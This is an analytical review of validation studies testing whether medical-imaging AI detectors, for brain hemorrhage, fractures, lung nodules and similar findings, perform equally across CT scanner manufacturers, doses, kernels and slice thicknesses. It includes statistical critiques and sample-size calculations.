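*Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested CINA-CSpine, which detects acute neck fractures, on 328 scans from two teleradiology companies, one American and one French, and a university hospital in Irvine, California. *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors* (Takemura, Miyake and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector for tumors at the front of the chest, between the lungs, on 164 scans from 121 Japanese hospitals that had supplied no development data. *Validation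 of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, 2021) tested CINA, the hemorrhage software later used in the Veterans Affairs teleradiology program, on 814 scans from the Irvine hospital and the same American company. Avicenna.AI makes both CINA products, and its employees took part in both studies.

The table gives sensitivity, the number of scans with disease and the 95% confidence interval.

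| Manufacturer | Neck fractures (Sung) | Chest tumors (Takemura) | Hemorrhage (McLouth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 90% of 52 (79–97) | 92% of 37 (80–100) | 92% of 97 (84–96) |
| Siemens | 87% of 39 (73–96) | 97% of 35 (91–100) | 97% of 60 (88–100) |
| Canon | 93% of 30 (78–99) | 96% of 80 (90–100) | 94% of 34 (80–99) |
| Philips | 91% of 34 (76–98) | 100% of 6 (54–100) | 84% of 64 (73–92) |
| Fujifilm | 100% of 1 (3–100) | 100% of 6 (54–100) | – |

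The hemorrhage intervals follow from the published counts, as do those for the two groups of six tumor scans, if each scan showed one tumor. (The fracture groups add up to 156, one more than the study's total.)

The study found no significant difference between manufacturers in sensitivity for fractures (p = 0.91), but the 95% interval for the difference between Canon and Siemens runs from about 8 percentage points higher for Siemens to 20 points higher for Canon. The study also provides little evidence on sensitivity outside the United States, because the French company supplied only six scans with fractures. All the scans had slices of 1.25 mm or less and a sharp kernel, so hospitals that use thicker slices can't assume the same results.

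The tumor scans were also alike, all with 5 mm slices and soft-tissue kernels. Only 39 of the 164 tumors were under 5 cm across, and a large mass is hard to miss on any scanner. The differences in sensitivity are too small to rank the manufacturers, and their order changes with how closely the detector's outline must match the radiologists'. With the 10% overlap required in the table, GE scanners had the lowest sensitivity. With a required overlap of 50%, Canon scanners had the lowest, at 84%, compared with 87% for GE and 91% for Siemens.

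### Why similar AUCs are not enough

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Generalizability of a Deep Learning-Based Fully Automated Algorithm* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) tested software that detects narrowed coronary arteries on 527 patients from 27 Chinese hospitals. The scanners were made by GE, Siemens, Philips, Toshiba and United Imaging. The software found 90% of the patients with a narrowing of at least 50%, but the investigators compared the brands by AUC, not sensitivity. The AUC per patient ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across subgroups by brand, number of detector rows, sex, age and region, with no significant differences.

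That range is wide, given that Yu and colleagues called a loss of 0.10 substantial in their review of external validation. The comparison between brands had little power to detect a difference that size because 83.5% of the patients had the disease, leaving fewer than 90 without it. If each brand had supplied a fifth of the patients, a difference in AUC between two brands would have had to be about 0.13 to be statistically significant. All the scanners had at least 64 detector rows, so the study doesn't cover older machines with fewer.

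Even equal AUCs would not guarantee equal sensitivity at a fixed operating threshold. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* gives an example from breast X-rays. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens machines and 0.92 on another manufacturer's. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% and specificity 86.4% on the Siemens machines, compared with 81.8% and 89.7% on the others. The system generally gave lower scores to the second manufacturer's images, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Differences between the patients imaged on each manufacturer's machines may also have contributed.

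### Hemorrhage detection by manufacturer and detector rows

The largest gap between sizable groups in the table is in hemorrhage detection. CINA found 58 of 60 bleeds on Siemens scanners and 54 of 64 on Philips scanners. The difference between these two is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but there are six such pairs among the four manufacturers, which makes a chance finding more likely. A single test across all four gives p = 0.09.

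The size of the bleeds could also explain the gap. CINA found 72% of bleeds smaller than 5 mL, missing 22, and found every larger one. If these rates were the same on all scanners, 55% of the Philips bleeds and 12% of the Siemens bleeds would have to be smaller than 5 mL to produce the observed sensitivities. That would be a big difference in case mix, but McLouth and colleagues do not report bleed size by manufacturer, so readers cannot check it.

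The study also groups scans by the number of detector rows, a rough guide to a scanner's age:

| Detector rows | Scans with hemorrhage | Found | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–16 | 14 | 11 | 79% (49–95) |
| 17–32 | 91 | 86 | 95% (88–98) |
| 33–64 | 111 | 101 | 91% (84–96) |
| More than 64 | 25 | 24 | 96% (80–100) |

Sensitivity was lowest on scanners with 9 to 16 detector rows, but this is weak evidence that older equipment leads to missed bleeds. If the number of rows made no difference, chance would still produce at least three misses among 14 bleeds about 9% of the time. The result is still a reason to test older scanners properly.

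A separate table reports results for CINA's software for detecting blocked brain arteries. Only 15 of the scans came from machines with 9 to 16 detector rows, and five of those showed a blockage. The software found all five, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 48% to 100%, so this result is very weak evidence that the software works well on older scanners.

The blocked-artery results by manufacturer appear to contain an error, because the sensitivities are identical to those for hemorrhage. The Philips figure of 84.4% would mean the software missed about ten of 62 blockages, but it missed only three across all scanners. The hemorrhage figures don't have this problem, since their counts add up to the study's total.

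### Studies that found a difference

*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* (Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues, 2025) found a difference in specificity between two scanner models from the same manufacturer, Siemens. The study used Aidoc's software to look for blood clots in the lungs on chest scans ordered for other reasons, from 5,042 patients at Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London. Specificity was 99.9% on the SOMATOM Force and 99.4% on the SOMATOM Edge (p = 0.01). Because clots were rare, this small difference made alarms much less reliable on the Edge. The published figures imply that 7 of 18 alarms were false on the Edge, compared with 5 of 70 on the Force.

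Sensitivity did not differ significantly between scanners. It was 97.0% on the Force, 91.7% on the Edge and 100% on a Philips scanner, but the Edge figure is based on 12 clots (95% confidence interval 62–100%) and the Philips figure on five (48–100%).

These sensitivities are also likely to be far too high. Radiologists reviewed all 93 scans that the software flagged but only 106 usable scans from the nearly 5,000 it didn't flag, and they found three missed clots among those 106. The investigators counted every unreviewed scan as free of clots. If the rate of three in 106 held for all unflagged scans, the software would have missed about 140 clots, and its overall sensitivity would be 37% instead of the reported 96.4%. This estimate is very uncertain, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the miss rate (0.6%) implies about 29 missed clots and a sensitivity of 74%. The study therefore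 can't establish whether the software misses more clots on one scanner than on another.

Ambrogio and colleagues suggest that scanner age and reconstruction method could explain the differences between scanners, but they tested neither. Reconstruction does not obviously explain the false alarms. The investigators report that the Siemens scanners use the same advanced iterative method, while the Philips scanner, which uses an older one, produced no false alarms.

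*Name that manufacturer* (Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues, 2020) found a much larger effect in a more controlled experiment. The researchers collected 782 head scans from two Boston hospitals, half from GE scanners and half from Siemens, with similar patient ages and sexes in each half. They inserted an artificial sphere into half of the scans from each manufacturer to imitate a tumor or bleed. For the easy task, the spheres had a radius of 21 to 26 mm and an average value of 50 HU. For the hard task, 35% of these were replaced with smaller, fainter spheres. The researchers then trained networks on scans from one manufacturer or both and tested them on 81 new scans from each manufacturer.

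| Training scans | Task | Sensitivity, GE / Siemens | Specificity, GE / Siemens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE only | Easy | 99% / 100% | 98% / 66% |
| GE only | Hard | 93% / 89% | 83% / 46% |
| Siemens only | Easy | 93% / 95% | 98% / 97% |
| Siemens only | Hard | 27% / 43% | 90% / 88% |
| Both | Easy | 100% / 100% | 100% / 97% |
| Both | Hard | 61% / 59% | 78% / 75% |

Networks trained only on GE scans kept most of their sensitivity on Siemens scans but produced many more false positives. On the hard task, their AUC also fell from 0.96 to 0.78, so changing the threshold could not have recovered all of the lost performance. This is good evidence that the manufacturer of the training scans can affect a network's performance, since the investigators controlled the spheres and balanced the patients.

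The evidence that sensitivity falls is weaker. On the hard task, networks trained only on Siemens scans found 43% of the spheres in Siemens scans and 27% of those in GE scans. But each test group contained only 40 scans with spheres, and on a task of medium difficulty, networks trained this way did slightly better on GE scans. Training on Siemens scans alone succeeded about half as often as training on GE scans alone, so poor training in general may explain some of the low figures.

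A network trained to identify the manufacturer was right about 98% of the time. Training on scans from both manufacturers still nearly closed the gap between them. On the hard task, however, networks trained on both had a sensitivity of 61% on GE scans, compared with 93% for networks trained on GE scans alone.

The investigators placed the spheres in finished images, so the scanner had not blurred them or added noise to them as it would with a real lesion. The experiment therefore tests how a network responds to a different background, and it may underestimate how much a change of scanner affects sensitivity.

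### How many cases a comparison needs

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a large one. Takemura and colleagues give a sensitivity of 1.00 for both Fujifilm and Philips at the 10% overlap, with a confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.00. This interval cannot be right as a measure of uncertainty. A detector with a true sensitivity of 60% would find six out of six tumors with a probability of

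0.6⁶ = 4.7%,

or about one time in 21. The exact 95% interval extends even lower, to 54%. Intervals of zero width typically arise when software estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed cases. If the detector found all six tumors, every resample also contains only found tumors.

To compare two manufacturers properly, investigators need enough diseased scans from each. Suppose that the true sensitivity is p₁ on one manufacturer's scanners and p₂ on the other's. The number of diseased scans needed from each is approximately

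n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as its power. For sensitivities of 95% and 88%, the calculation is

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1056) / 0.07² = 245.

A study therefore needs about 250 diseased scans per manufacturer. If 10% of scans show the disease, that means about 2,500 consecutive scans from each manufacturer, or 10,000 for four manufacturers. Larger differences in sensitivity take fewer scans to detect. Distinguishing 95% from 80% takes 73 diseased scans per manufacturer, while distinguishing 95% from 90% takes 432.

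All the groups in the first table are well below 245. With 52 fractures on GE scanners and 39 on Siemens scanners, Sung and colleagues had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 88%. Smaller samples can reveal little more than an extreme failure. *Image-Level Data Augmentation for Radiomics-Based Classification*, for example, describes models trained on 42 patients scanned on GE machines to detect living cancer in lymph nodes after treatment. On 13 patients scanned on Siemens machines, one model had an AUC of 0.88, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and the investigators rightly drew no conclusion about other scanners.

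The 10% hemorrhage rate used in the calculation is realistic for head scans. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, 314 of 2,960 scans (10.6%) contained a hemorrhage. The rate was slightly lower in Pettet, West and colleagues' *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (2024), which covers a random sample of 1,315 urgent head scans from 44 British hospitals. Qure.ai's qER software found 96 of the 112 hemorrhages in that sample (85.7%).

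Pettet and colleagues planned the audit to measure overall agreement with radiologists on positive scans to within about 7 percentage points, and it did. If four manufacturers had each supplied a quarter of the bleeds, each group would have had 28 bleeds and a margin of error of about 13 points. A hospital group could conduct a sound audit of this size and still learn almost nothing about differences between its scanners. The 3,136 bleeds in the Emory abstract would be enough for a useful comparison if the investigators grouped them by scanner.

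### When the scanner and the hospital change together

A significant difference in sensitivity between scanners would not prove that the scanner caused it. A hospital network has good reason to put its newest scanner in its trauma center and an older one at a smaller hospital. The trauma center would see more large, fresh bleeds, while the smaller hospital might see more elderly patients with subtle ones. The two might also use different slice thicknesses. If the software missed more bleeds on the older scanner, any of these differences could be responsible.

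The low figure for Philips in the hemorrhage study combines the effects of a manufacturer, a hospital and a source of scans that was new to the algorithm. Only 14% of the Philips scans showed a bleed, compared with 48% to 67% for the other manufacturers, so the Philips patients came from a different mix of sources. The teleradiology company supplied only 191 scans without a bleed, so at least 206 of the 397 such scans from Philips machines came from the Irvine hospital. All of the algorithm's training data had come from the teleradiology company.

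However, at least three of the ten bleeds missed on Philips scanners must have come from outside the hospital, because the software missed only seven bleeds in the entire Pacific region, which includes Irvine.

In the fracture study, 22 of the 34 Philips scans with fractures came from one hospital, Irvine. It supplied no scans from other manufacturers, so the study can't compare Philips with another manufacturer within that hospital. Collecting more scans from Irvine would not help. A useful comparison would need hospitals that each have scanners from several manufacturers, or many hospitals for each manufacturer so that other differences between hospitals could average out.

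### What a fair comparison adjusts for

One approach is to analyze all scans with disease in a single regression model, such as

log-odds of a flag = a + b × scanner + c × lesion size + d × care setting + e × slice thickness + hospital effect.

The coefficient b estimates the difference between two scanners for lesions of the same size, in the same care setting and with the same slice thickness. Lesion size should be a measurement where possible, not a category such as "small." The low sensitivity among Emory's outpatients suggests that care setting matters too. A fuller model would also include the lesion's age and location.

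The hospital effect allows sensitivity to vary between hospitals for reasons that the other terms do not capture. Scans from one hospital tend to resemble each other, so 25 of them contain less information than 25 scans from 25 hospitals. If each hospital uses one manufacturer, the number of cases needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of diseased scans per hospital and ρ is the correlation between results within a hospital. With 25 diseased scans per hospital and a correlation of only 0.02, the factor is 1.48. The 245 cases per manufacturer then become 363, from about 15 hospitals. An analysis that ignores this clustering will produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

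The number of missed lesions limits how many terms a statistical model can include to adjust for other differences. A rough rule of thumb is ten misses per term. McLouth and colleagues had 22 misses in their data, enough for about two terms, so they could not have adjusted reliably for everything that might differ between the manufacturers.

Whether to adjust a comparison between manufacturers for slice thickness depends on its purpose. CINA detected all 23 bleeds on slices thinner than 2.5 mm and 90.5% of the 232 on thicker slices. If one manufacturer's scanners mostly produce thick slices, adjusting for thickness would remove part of the difference in sensitivity that a hospital using those scanners would experience. The hospital needs the unadjusted result to decide whether the software is safe on its current images. An engineer would need to adjust for thickness to find out whether anything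 else causes the misses. The same applies to radiation dose and reconstruction kernel.

### Why the manufacturer is a coarse label

Scanners from one manufacturer, such as Siemens or GE, can differ in age, detectors, dose, kernel and reconstruction method. The hemorrhage study alone included 16 GE models and 13 Siemens models. An average over so many models can hide poor results on one of them. A software update can also change a hospital's images considerably, even if the hospital keeps the same manufacturer.

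*CT Texture Analysis Challenges* reviews experiments on differences between scanners. Mackin and colleagues scanned one phantom on 16 scanners from four manufacturers and found that measurements of image texture varied about as much between scanners as between patients. But each scanner used its own standard protocol, so the variation came from the settings as well as the equipment. In another phantom experiment cited by the review, texture measurements became less reproducible when the protocol changed and were not reproducible at all when the manufacturer changed. That experiment used cone-beam CT, a different type of scanner, so the result may not apply fully to ordinary hospital CT.

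Studies could often group scans more informatively without collecting new ones, because the DICOM metadata stored with each image usually include the scanner model, slice thickness, kernel name and tube current. Kernel names do not correspond between manufacturers, so measured noise and sharpness would be better still for comparisons across manufacturers. These groups would still contain different patients. To isolate the effect of a kernel, investigators can reconstruct the same scan with different kernels, which keeps the patient and the lesion the same.

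## Experiments that change only the image: dose, kernel and slice thickness

Investigators can test how a scanner setting affects an algorithm by running the algorithm on two versions of the same scan that differ only in that setting. If the algorithm flags a bleed in one version and misses it in the other, the change in the image caused the difference.

Pairing also reduces the number of cases a study needs, because only the lesions that the algorithm finds in one version and misses in the other carry information about the setting. Suppose a change of setting makes the algorithm lose a share L of the lesions and gain a share G. With the same significance level and power as in the comparison of manufacturers, the number of diseased scans needed is approximately

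n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (L + G) / (L − G)².

If sensitivity falls from 95% to 88% and the algorithm detects no new lesions, the comparison needs 7.84 × 0.07 / 0.07² = 112 scans. If the algorithm misses 9% of the lesions that it detected before the change and detects 2% that it had missed, with both percentages taken from all lesions, it needs 176. Comparing two manufacturers in different patients needs 245 scans showing disease from each, or 490 in total.

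### How to change one setting

The most realistic approach is to reconstruct the scanner's raw data a second time with another kernel, reconstruction method or slice thickness. Both images come from the same X-rays and contain the same patient movement. But hospitals rarely keep raw data for long, and a second reconstruction can't show what another detector would have recorded.

Without raw data, investigators can alter the finished image. Adding random noise imitates a lower dose, and the square-root rule gives the right amount. At a fraction f of the original dose, the noise rises from σ to σ/√f. Independent noise adds in squares, so the noise to add is

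σ × √(1/f − 1).

The added noise has a standard deviation of σ at half the dose and 1.73σ at a quarter of it, where σ is the noise at full dose. This method reproduces the amount of noise but not its pattern. Real CT noise has a grain that depends on the kernel, forms streaks across dense regions such as the shoulders, and is processed by any iterative or deep-learning method the scanner uses. A network may average away speckle that varies independently from voxel to voxel more easily than a coarse grain with clumps the size of small lesions.

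Averaging neighboring slices simulates thicker ones. This reproduces the partial volume effect if the original slices are thin enough, but a hospital's real thick slices may also be reconstructed with a different kernel.

Phantoms let investigators change everything about the scan, including the scanner and the true dose, because repeated exposure harms nobody. However, phantoms lack the variety of real patients.

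### Thick slices and bleeding in the head

The best evidence on slice thickness comes from a study of a commercial product, Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma. Hillis, Bizzo and colleagues, in *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Model for Identification of Intracranial Hemorrhage Subtypes*, tested it on head scans taken at five US hospitals between 2016 and 2022. Hospitals often store both a thin-slice and a thick-slice series from one head scan. The investigators ran the software separately on each available series, counting slices up to 1.5 mm as thin and those above 1.5 mm and up to 5 mm as thick.

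The neuroradiologists who made the reference diagnoses could see the whole study, so a bleed visible only on thin slices could count as a miss for the software on the thick series. In the Danish study, the experts and the software both worked from 5 mm slices. For each scan with a bleed, the investigators included the next scan without a bleed from the same scanner, so that recognizing the scanner could not help the software.

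Hillis and colleagues report AUCs. The product's clearance summary, published by the FDA (2023), appears to describe the same study and adds sensitivity and specificity at fixed thresholds. The table shows results for three types of bleed at a threshold common to both series. The summary gives no common threshold for subarachnoid bleeding.

| Type of bleed | AUC, thin / thick | Sensitivity, thin / thick | Specificity, thin / thick |
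|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural or epidural (between brain and skull) | 0.973 / 0.942 | 91.4% / 82.4% | 86.7% / 89.6% |
| Subarachnoid | 0.993 / 0.966 | – | – |
| Intra-axial (in the brain tissue) | 0.969 / 0.966 | 93.1% / 90.3% | 85.6% / 90.3% |
| Intraventricular (in the brain's fluid-filled chambers) | 0.987 / 0.983 | 95.9% / 92.3% | 90.9% / 89.2% |

The software missed about twice the share of subdural and epidural bleeds on thick slices as on thin ones. With a stricter threshold, sensitivity on thin slices was 89.1% and specificity was 94.9%, both higher than on thick slices. Lowering the threshold for thick slices would not fully close this gap, because it would raise sensitivity but push specificity further below that of thin slices.

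For intra-axial bleeds, by contrast, lowering the threshold from 0.32 to 0.20 on thick slices gave a sensitivity of 93.4% and a specificity of 85.1%, almost exactly the thin-slice result. Sensitivity at the shared threshold had fallen with thick slices, but the AUC hardly changed. The thick slices therefore seem to have lowered the scores of all scans by a similar amount without removing much information.

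The software found 87.4% of subarachnoid bleeds on thick slices at a threshold of 0.030, and 93.9% on thin slices at a threshold of 0.060. Lowering the threshold cannot reduce sensitivity, so at 0.030 the software would have found at least 93.9% on thin slices. Sensitivity at 0.030 would therefore be at least 6.5 percentage points higher on thin slices than on thick ones.

The partial volume effect would produce this pattern. Subdural blood often forms a thin layer against the skull, and subarachnoid blood spreads as a film through the grooves of the brain, so either one easily blends with its surroundings in a thick slice. Bleeds within brain tissue tend to be more compact.

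The comparison is not perfectly paired, since 1,485 scans had a thin series and 1,878 had a thick one. Hillis and colleagues included 2,006 scans in all, so if the two documents cover the same scans, at least 1,357 had both series. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the remaining scans could explain the gap in sensitivity for subdural and epidural bleeding only if the software found about 60% of the bleeds in scans that had a thick series alone, compared with 91% in the others. Case mix seems unlikely to produce a difference that large, although hospitals that store only thick slices could well have older scanners or different patients.

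Hospitals also often use different kernels for their thin and thick series, so thickness may not be the only difference between the images. The figures in the clearance summary come from the manufacturer's submission. Still, the effect is in the same direction as in the earlier CINA results, which would be weak evidence alone because the thin and thick slices came from different patients.

### A simulated test on lung nodules

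*Beyond Benchmarks* (Soliman, 2026), a preprint from March, compared the effects of slice thickness and dose in a single experiment. The targets were lung nodules, small round spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. Soliman took 21 chest scans from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection in which four radiologists marked the nodules on every scan, and counted 126 nodules that at least three of them had marked.

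The detector was a free network from MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging AI. It draws boxes around suspected nodules and gives each box a confidence score from 0 to 1. Soliman counted a nodule as found if a box with a score of at least 0.5 lay within 15 mm of it. Adding noise simulated the lower doses, and averaging neighboring slices simulated the thicker ones.

| Condition | Nodules found, of 126 | Sensitivity |
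|---|---|---|
| Original scan | 57 | 45.2% |
| 50% dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| 25% dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The detector found 24 fewer nodules with 5 mm slices, a relative loss of 42%. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The published totals don't reveal how many nodules the detector gained while losing others, but even with the greatest possible number of gains, the difference would have a p-value of about 0.01. (This treats the 126 nodules as independent, which overstates the certainty, because they came from only 21 scans.)

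At the lower doses and with 3 mm slices, the detector found four or five fewer nodules than on the original scans, a difference too small to establish a loss of sensitivity. If it missed five nodules it had found on the original scans and found no new ones, the p-value would be 0.06, and any new finds would raise it. The 3 mm condition was also milder than it sounds, because the processed scans had slices 2.5 mm apart.

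The simulated doses are also hard to interpret. The preprint describes them both as reductions of 25% and 50% and as 25% and 50% of the original dose. The second reading fits the discussion of the results better. The stated formula makes the added noise proportional to 1/√f, where f is the fraction of the original dose, but it should be proportional to √(1/f − 1). Under this formula, the quarter-dose images receive 1.41 times as much added noise as the half-dose images instead of 1.73 times, which makes the two conditions too similar. The preprint does not give the absolute amount of noise in either condition.

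### Why the baseline is suspect

A more serious problem is that the detector missed more than half of the nodules before Soliman changed anything. Soliman presents this low baseline as an example of algorithms performing worse on external data, but the scans were not external, because they came from LIDC-IDRI, the same collection as the detector's training data. The detector was trained on data from LUNA16, a nodule detection competition whose organizers kept 888 of the 1,018 scans in LIDC-IDRI (Setio, Traverso and colleagues, 2016, *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules*).

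If Soliman's 21 scans are typical of the collection, about 18 of them belong to LUNA16. That competition divides its scans into ten parts so that developers can train on nine and test on the tenth. If MONAI's developers used this split, they trained their detector on about 16 of the 21 scans, and it probably performed unusually well on those.

The model card, *lung nodule ct detection*, gives an average recall (sensitivity) of 0.998. That figure isn't directly comparable with Soliman's, because recall of this kind normally includes boxes with low confidence scores, some of which a threshold of 0.5 would remove. But the card also gives an average precision of 0.852, so the detector generally ranked nodules above false alarms. Setio and colleagues report that a combination of the competition's leading systems found over 95% of nodules with less than one false alarm per scan. A sensitivity of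 45% on much the same data is far lower than these results.

The matching rule cannot explain the low baseline sensitivity of 45.2%. Soliman attributes the 15 mm limit to LUNA16, but that competition requires a mark to lie within the nodule's radius of its center, which is 3 mm for a nodule 6 mm across. The looser rule can only increase the measured sensitivity, since it counts a false alarm 12 mm away from a missed nodule as a detection.

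Soliman's count of 126 nodules in 21 scans, or six per scan, is also oddly high. LUNA16 has 1,186 nodules in 888 scans, or about 1.3 per scan, so 21 typical scans would contain about 28. He may have happened to choose scans with many nodules, or the program may have counted each radiologist's mark as a separate nodule. On average, 3.7 of the four radiologists marked each LUNA16 nodule, so this mistake would turn 28 nodules into about 100. The count may also have included nodules smaller than 3 mm, which LUNA16 does not use as targets. The detector was not trained to find these, so including them would inflate the count and lower the baseline.

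Several scans suggest a fault in the processing. One shrank to five slices when Soliman converted it to another file format, and he discarded it. In another, the detector assigned high confidence to locations that did not match the marked nodules. In a third, it detected nothing, although the radiologists had marked ten nodules.

Soliman regards the last two as failures of the model, but an error in converting the scans or the nodule positions would explain them at least as well. The left-right and front-back axes run in opposite directions in the original and new formats, so a mistake can put a nodule's recorded position on the wrong side of the chest. Soliman did check the orientation of the converted scans, which makes this mistake less likely. A better check would be to run the whole procedure on LUNA16 scans held out from training, using the competition's list of nodules, and see whether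 the detector reproduces its published performance.

If a fault hid the same nodules in every condition, the comparison between conditions could still be sound, and the 42% relative loss with 5 mm slices might be about right. But averaging slices also changes the distance between them, which the program uses to calculate where each detection lies. A fault in that calculation would affect the thick-slice condition more than the others. Soliman found that the 5 mm results were the worst at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. This is evidence against a simple downward shift in the scores, which a lower threshold would correct, but errors in position would produce the same pattern.

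LUNA16 excluded scans with slices thicker than 3 mm, so the detector had not been trained on 5 mm slices. Some of the loss may therefore reflect unfamiliar images rather than missing information, in which case training on thick slices could recover it. The preprint provides weak support for an effect that the hemorrhage study establishes more firmly, and the preprint's figures are not a sound basis for predicting how many nodules a hospital would miss.

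### Real changes of kernel

A second preprint, *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI* (Soliman, June 2026), examines kernels using the same type of detector. It used pairs of scans from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American trial of CT screening. A Siemens scanner had reconstructed each pair from the same raw data, once with a soft kernel (B30f) and once with a sharp one (B80f). These are real kernels, so the images contain the true changes in sharpness and noise.

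The detector's confidence did not differ significantly between the two kernels (p = 0.22), but its measurements did. The measured diameter changed by 0.27 mm on average, and for 8 of the 155 nodules (5.2%) it crossed the 6 or 8 mm limit in the Fleischner Society guidelines. Radiologists use these limits to decide whether and how soon to scan the patient again.

In a larger set of 367 nodules from 110 patients, 12% of those measuring 6 to 10 mm changed category (95% confidence interval 6 to 19%), and none of those above 10 mm did. Soliman counted a change only if the size measurement shifted by more than 0.41 mm, the variation expected between repeated scans. The true percentage could be somewhat higher, because the matching procedure rejected any pair of detections whose diameters differed by more than 2 mm.

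We can infer little about sensitivity from the unchanged confidence, because the analysis included only nodules that the detector had found with both kernels. A nodule found on the soft images but missed on the sharp ones would have been excluded. To measure missed disease, Soliman would have needed a list of nodules from radiologists and a count of how many the detector found with each kernel.

A change in measured size can also cause a missed finding. If software reports only nodules of at least 6 mm, a nodule that measures 6.1 mm with one kernel and 5.8 mm with the other will be reported only with the first, even if the detector gives it the same confidence score in both images. The measurement errors went in both directions, so a change of kernel could also cause unnecessary follow-up scans.

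Soliman then tested whether a sharp kernel affects the network the same way across manufacturers' scanners. He used 737 nodules in paired soft and sharp images from GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba scanners. For each manufacturer, he calculated the average change in the network's internal values when the kernel went from soft to sharp. The four changes pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

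He also trained a simple classifier to tell soft from sharp images using these internal values from three manufacturers, and tested it on the fourth. Its AUC was 0.94 to 0.98, about the same as when he trained and tested it within one manufacturer. A hospital group's findings about the effect of a sharp kernel on its GE scanners may therefore partly apply to its Philips scanners. But similar internal changes do not guarantee a similar number of misses, and Soliman did not compare sensitivity between the manufacturers.

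### When lower confidence becomes a miss

The June preprint also simulated changes in dose, kernel and slice thickness on about 180 scans from LIDC-IDRI. Added noise lowered the detector's confidence, mostly for nodules under 6 mm, but did not affect measured size. The simulated kernels changed measured size but not confidence. Soliman reports extremely small p-values for these contrasts, such as 5.9 × 10⁻³² for the effect of noise on confidence compared with that of the kernel. These p-values rule out chance but do not measure how far confidence fell.

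This result is compatible with the March experiment, in which noise barely changed sensitivity, because a lower score causes a miss only if it falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and noise lowers every score by 0.1. A nodule that scored 0.9 now scores 0.8 and is still found, while one that scored 0.55 drops to 0.45 and is missed. If few nodules originally scored between 0.5 and 0.6, sensitivity barely changes. Soliman acknowledges that misses remained rare in the June simulations and describes the drop in confidence as an early warning, not a demonstrated loss of sensitivity.

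Misses were rare in June, which also makes the March baseline look stranger, since both experiments used LIDC-IDRI scans and a MONAI detector trained on LUNA16. The comparison is only suggestive, because misses were recorded by patient in June and by nodule in March.

The real kernel pairs complicate the claim about noise, because the detector's confidence stayed the same even though the sharp kernel produced roughly five times as much fine-grained noise as the soft one. Either the detector tolerates this noise better than the simulated noise, or the most affected nodules were left out of the comparison because the detector missed them in one of the images. The simulation may also understate how fragile detection is, because most of its scans were probably in the training data, and networks tend to be more confident on those than on scans of new patients.

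Simulated kernels poorly predicted the size of real effects. The simulated kernel changed nodule diameters by about 1 mm, nearly four times as much as the real one, but changed image texture only about an eighth as much on Soliman's measure. A hospital that relied on this simulation would overestimate the kernel's effect on diameter measurements and underestimate its effect on texture.

Results for lung nodules are also a poor guide to how noise affects the detection of faint lesions elsewhere. A solid nodule is hundreds of HU brighter than the air-filled lung around it, so it remains visible in a noisy image. If noise doubles from 10 to 20 HU, the contrast-to-noise ratio falls from 50 to 25 for a nodule with 500 HU of contrast, and from 3 to 1.5 for a bleed with 30 HU. Hazy, non-solid nodules are closer to the bleed, and Soliman notes that his data contained few of them.

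An algorithm can look robust to changes in image quality because its task is easy. In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) tested a general-purpose network that outlines objects in images. The network outlined the spleen on 1,051 slices from 41 abdominal CT scans, with ten simulated changes in noise, blur, contrast, brightness and resolution. Basu scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap with the correct outline and 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.91 on the original images, and each change shifted it by less than 0.01. Noise and blur improved it slightly.

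However, Basu gave the network a box drawn around the correct answer, so it did not have to find the spleen. The spleen is also large enough to recognize at a quarter of the original resolution, while the same loss of resolution could erase a small nodule. Even in this easy test, the few failures on the original images came mostly from slices in which little or none of the spleen was visible.

### Lower doses with deep-learning reconstruction

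Many hospitals lower the dose and rely on a new reconstruction method to clean up the image, and simulated noise can't represent that combination. Jo, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT*, tested it on real patients without scanning anyone twice. Their scanner has two X-ray tubes, and they set one to deliver a quarter of the dose and the other three quarters. This gave them a true quarter-dose image from the first tube's readings and, from both tubes together, an image at the usual low dose taken at the same moment.

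The investigators cleaned up the quarter-dose images with ClariCT.AI, a deep-learning product, and used Siemens' iterative method for the usual-dose images. Three chest radiologists then looked for nodules of at least 6 mm in 100 patients. Across the three readers, sensitivity was 76.4% on the quarter-dose images and 72.2% on the usual-dose images, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35). An overall measure of detection differed by between −0.04 and 0.06, which was within the investigators' 0.1 limit for calling the quarter-dose images no worse.

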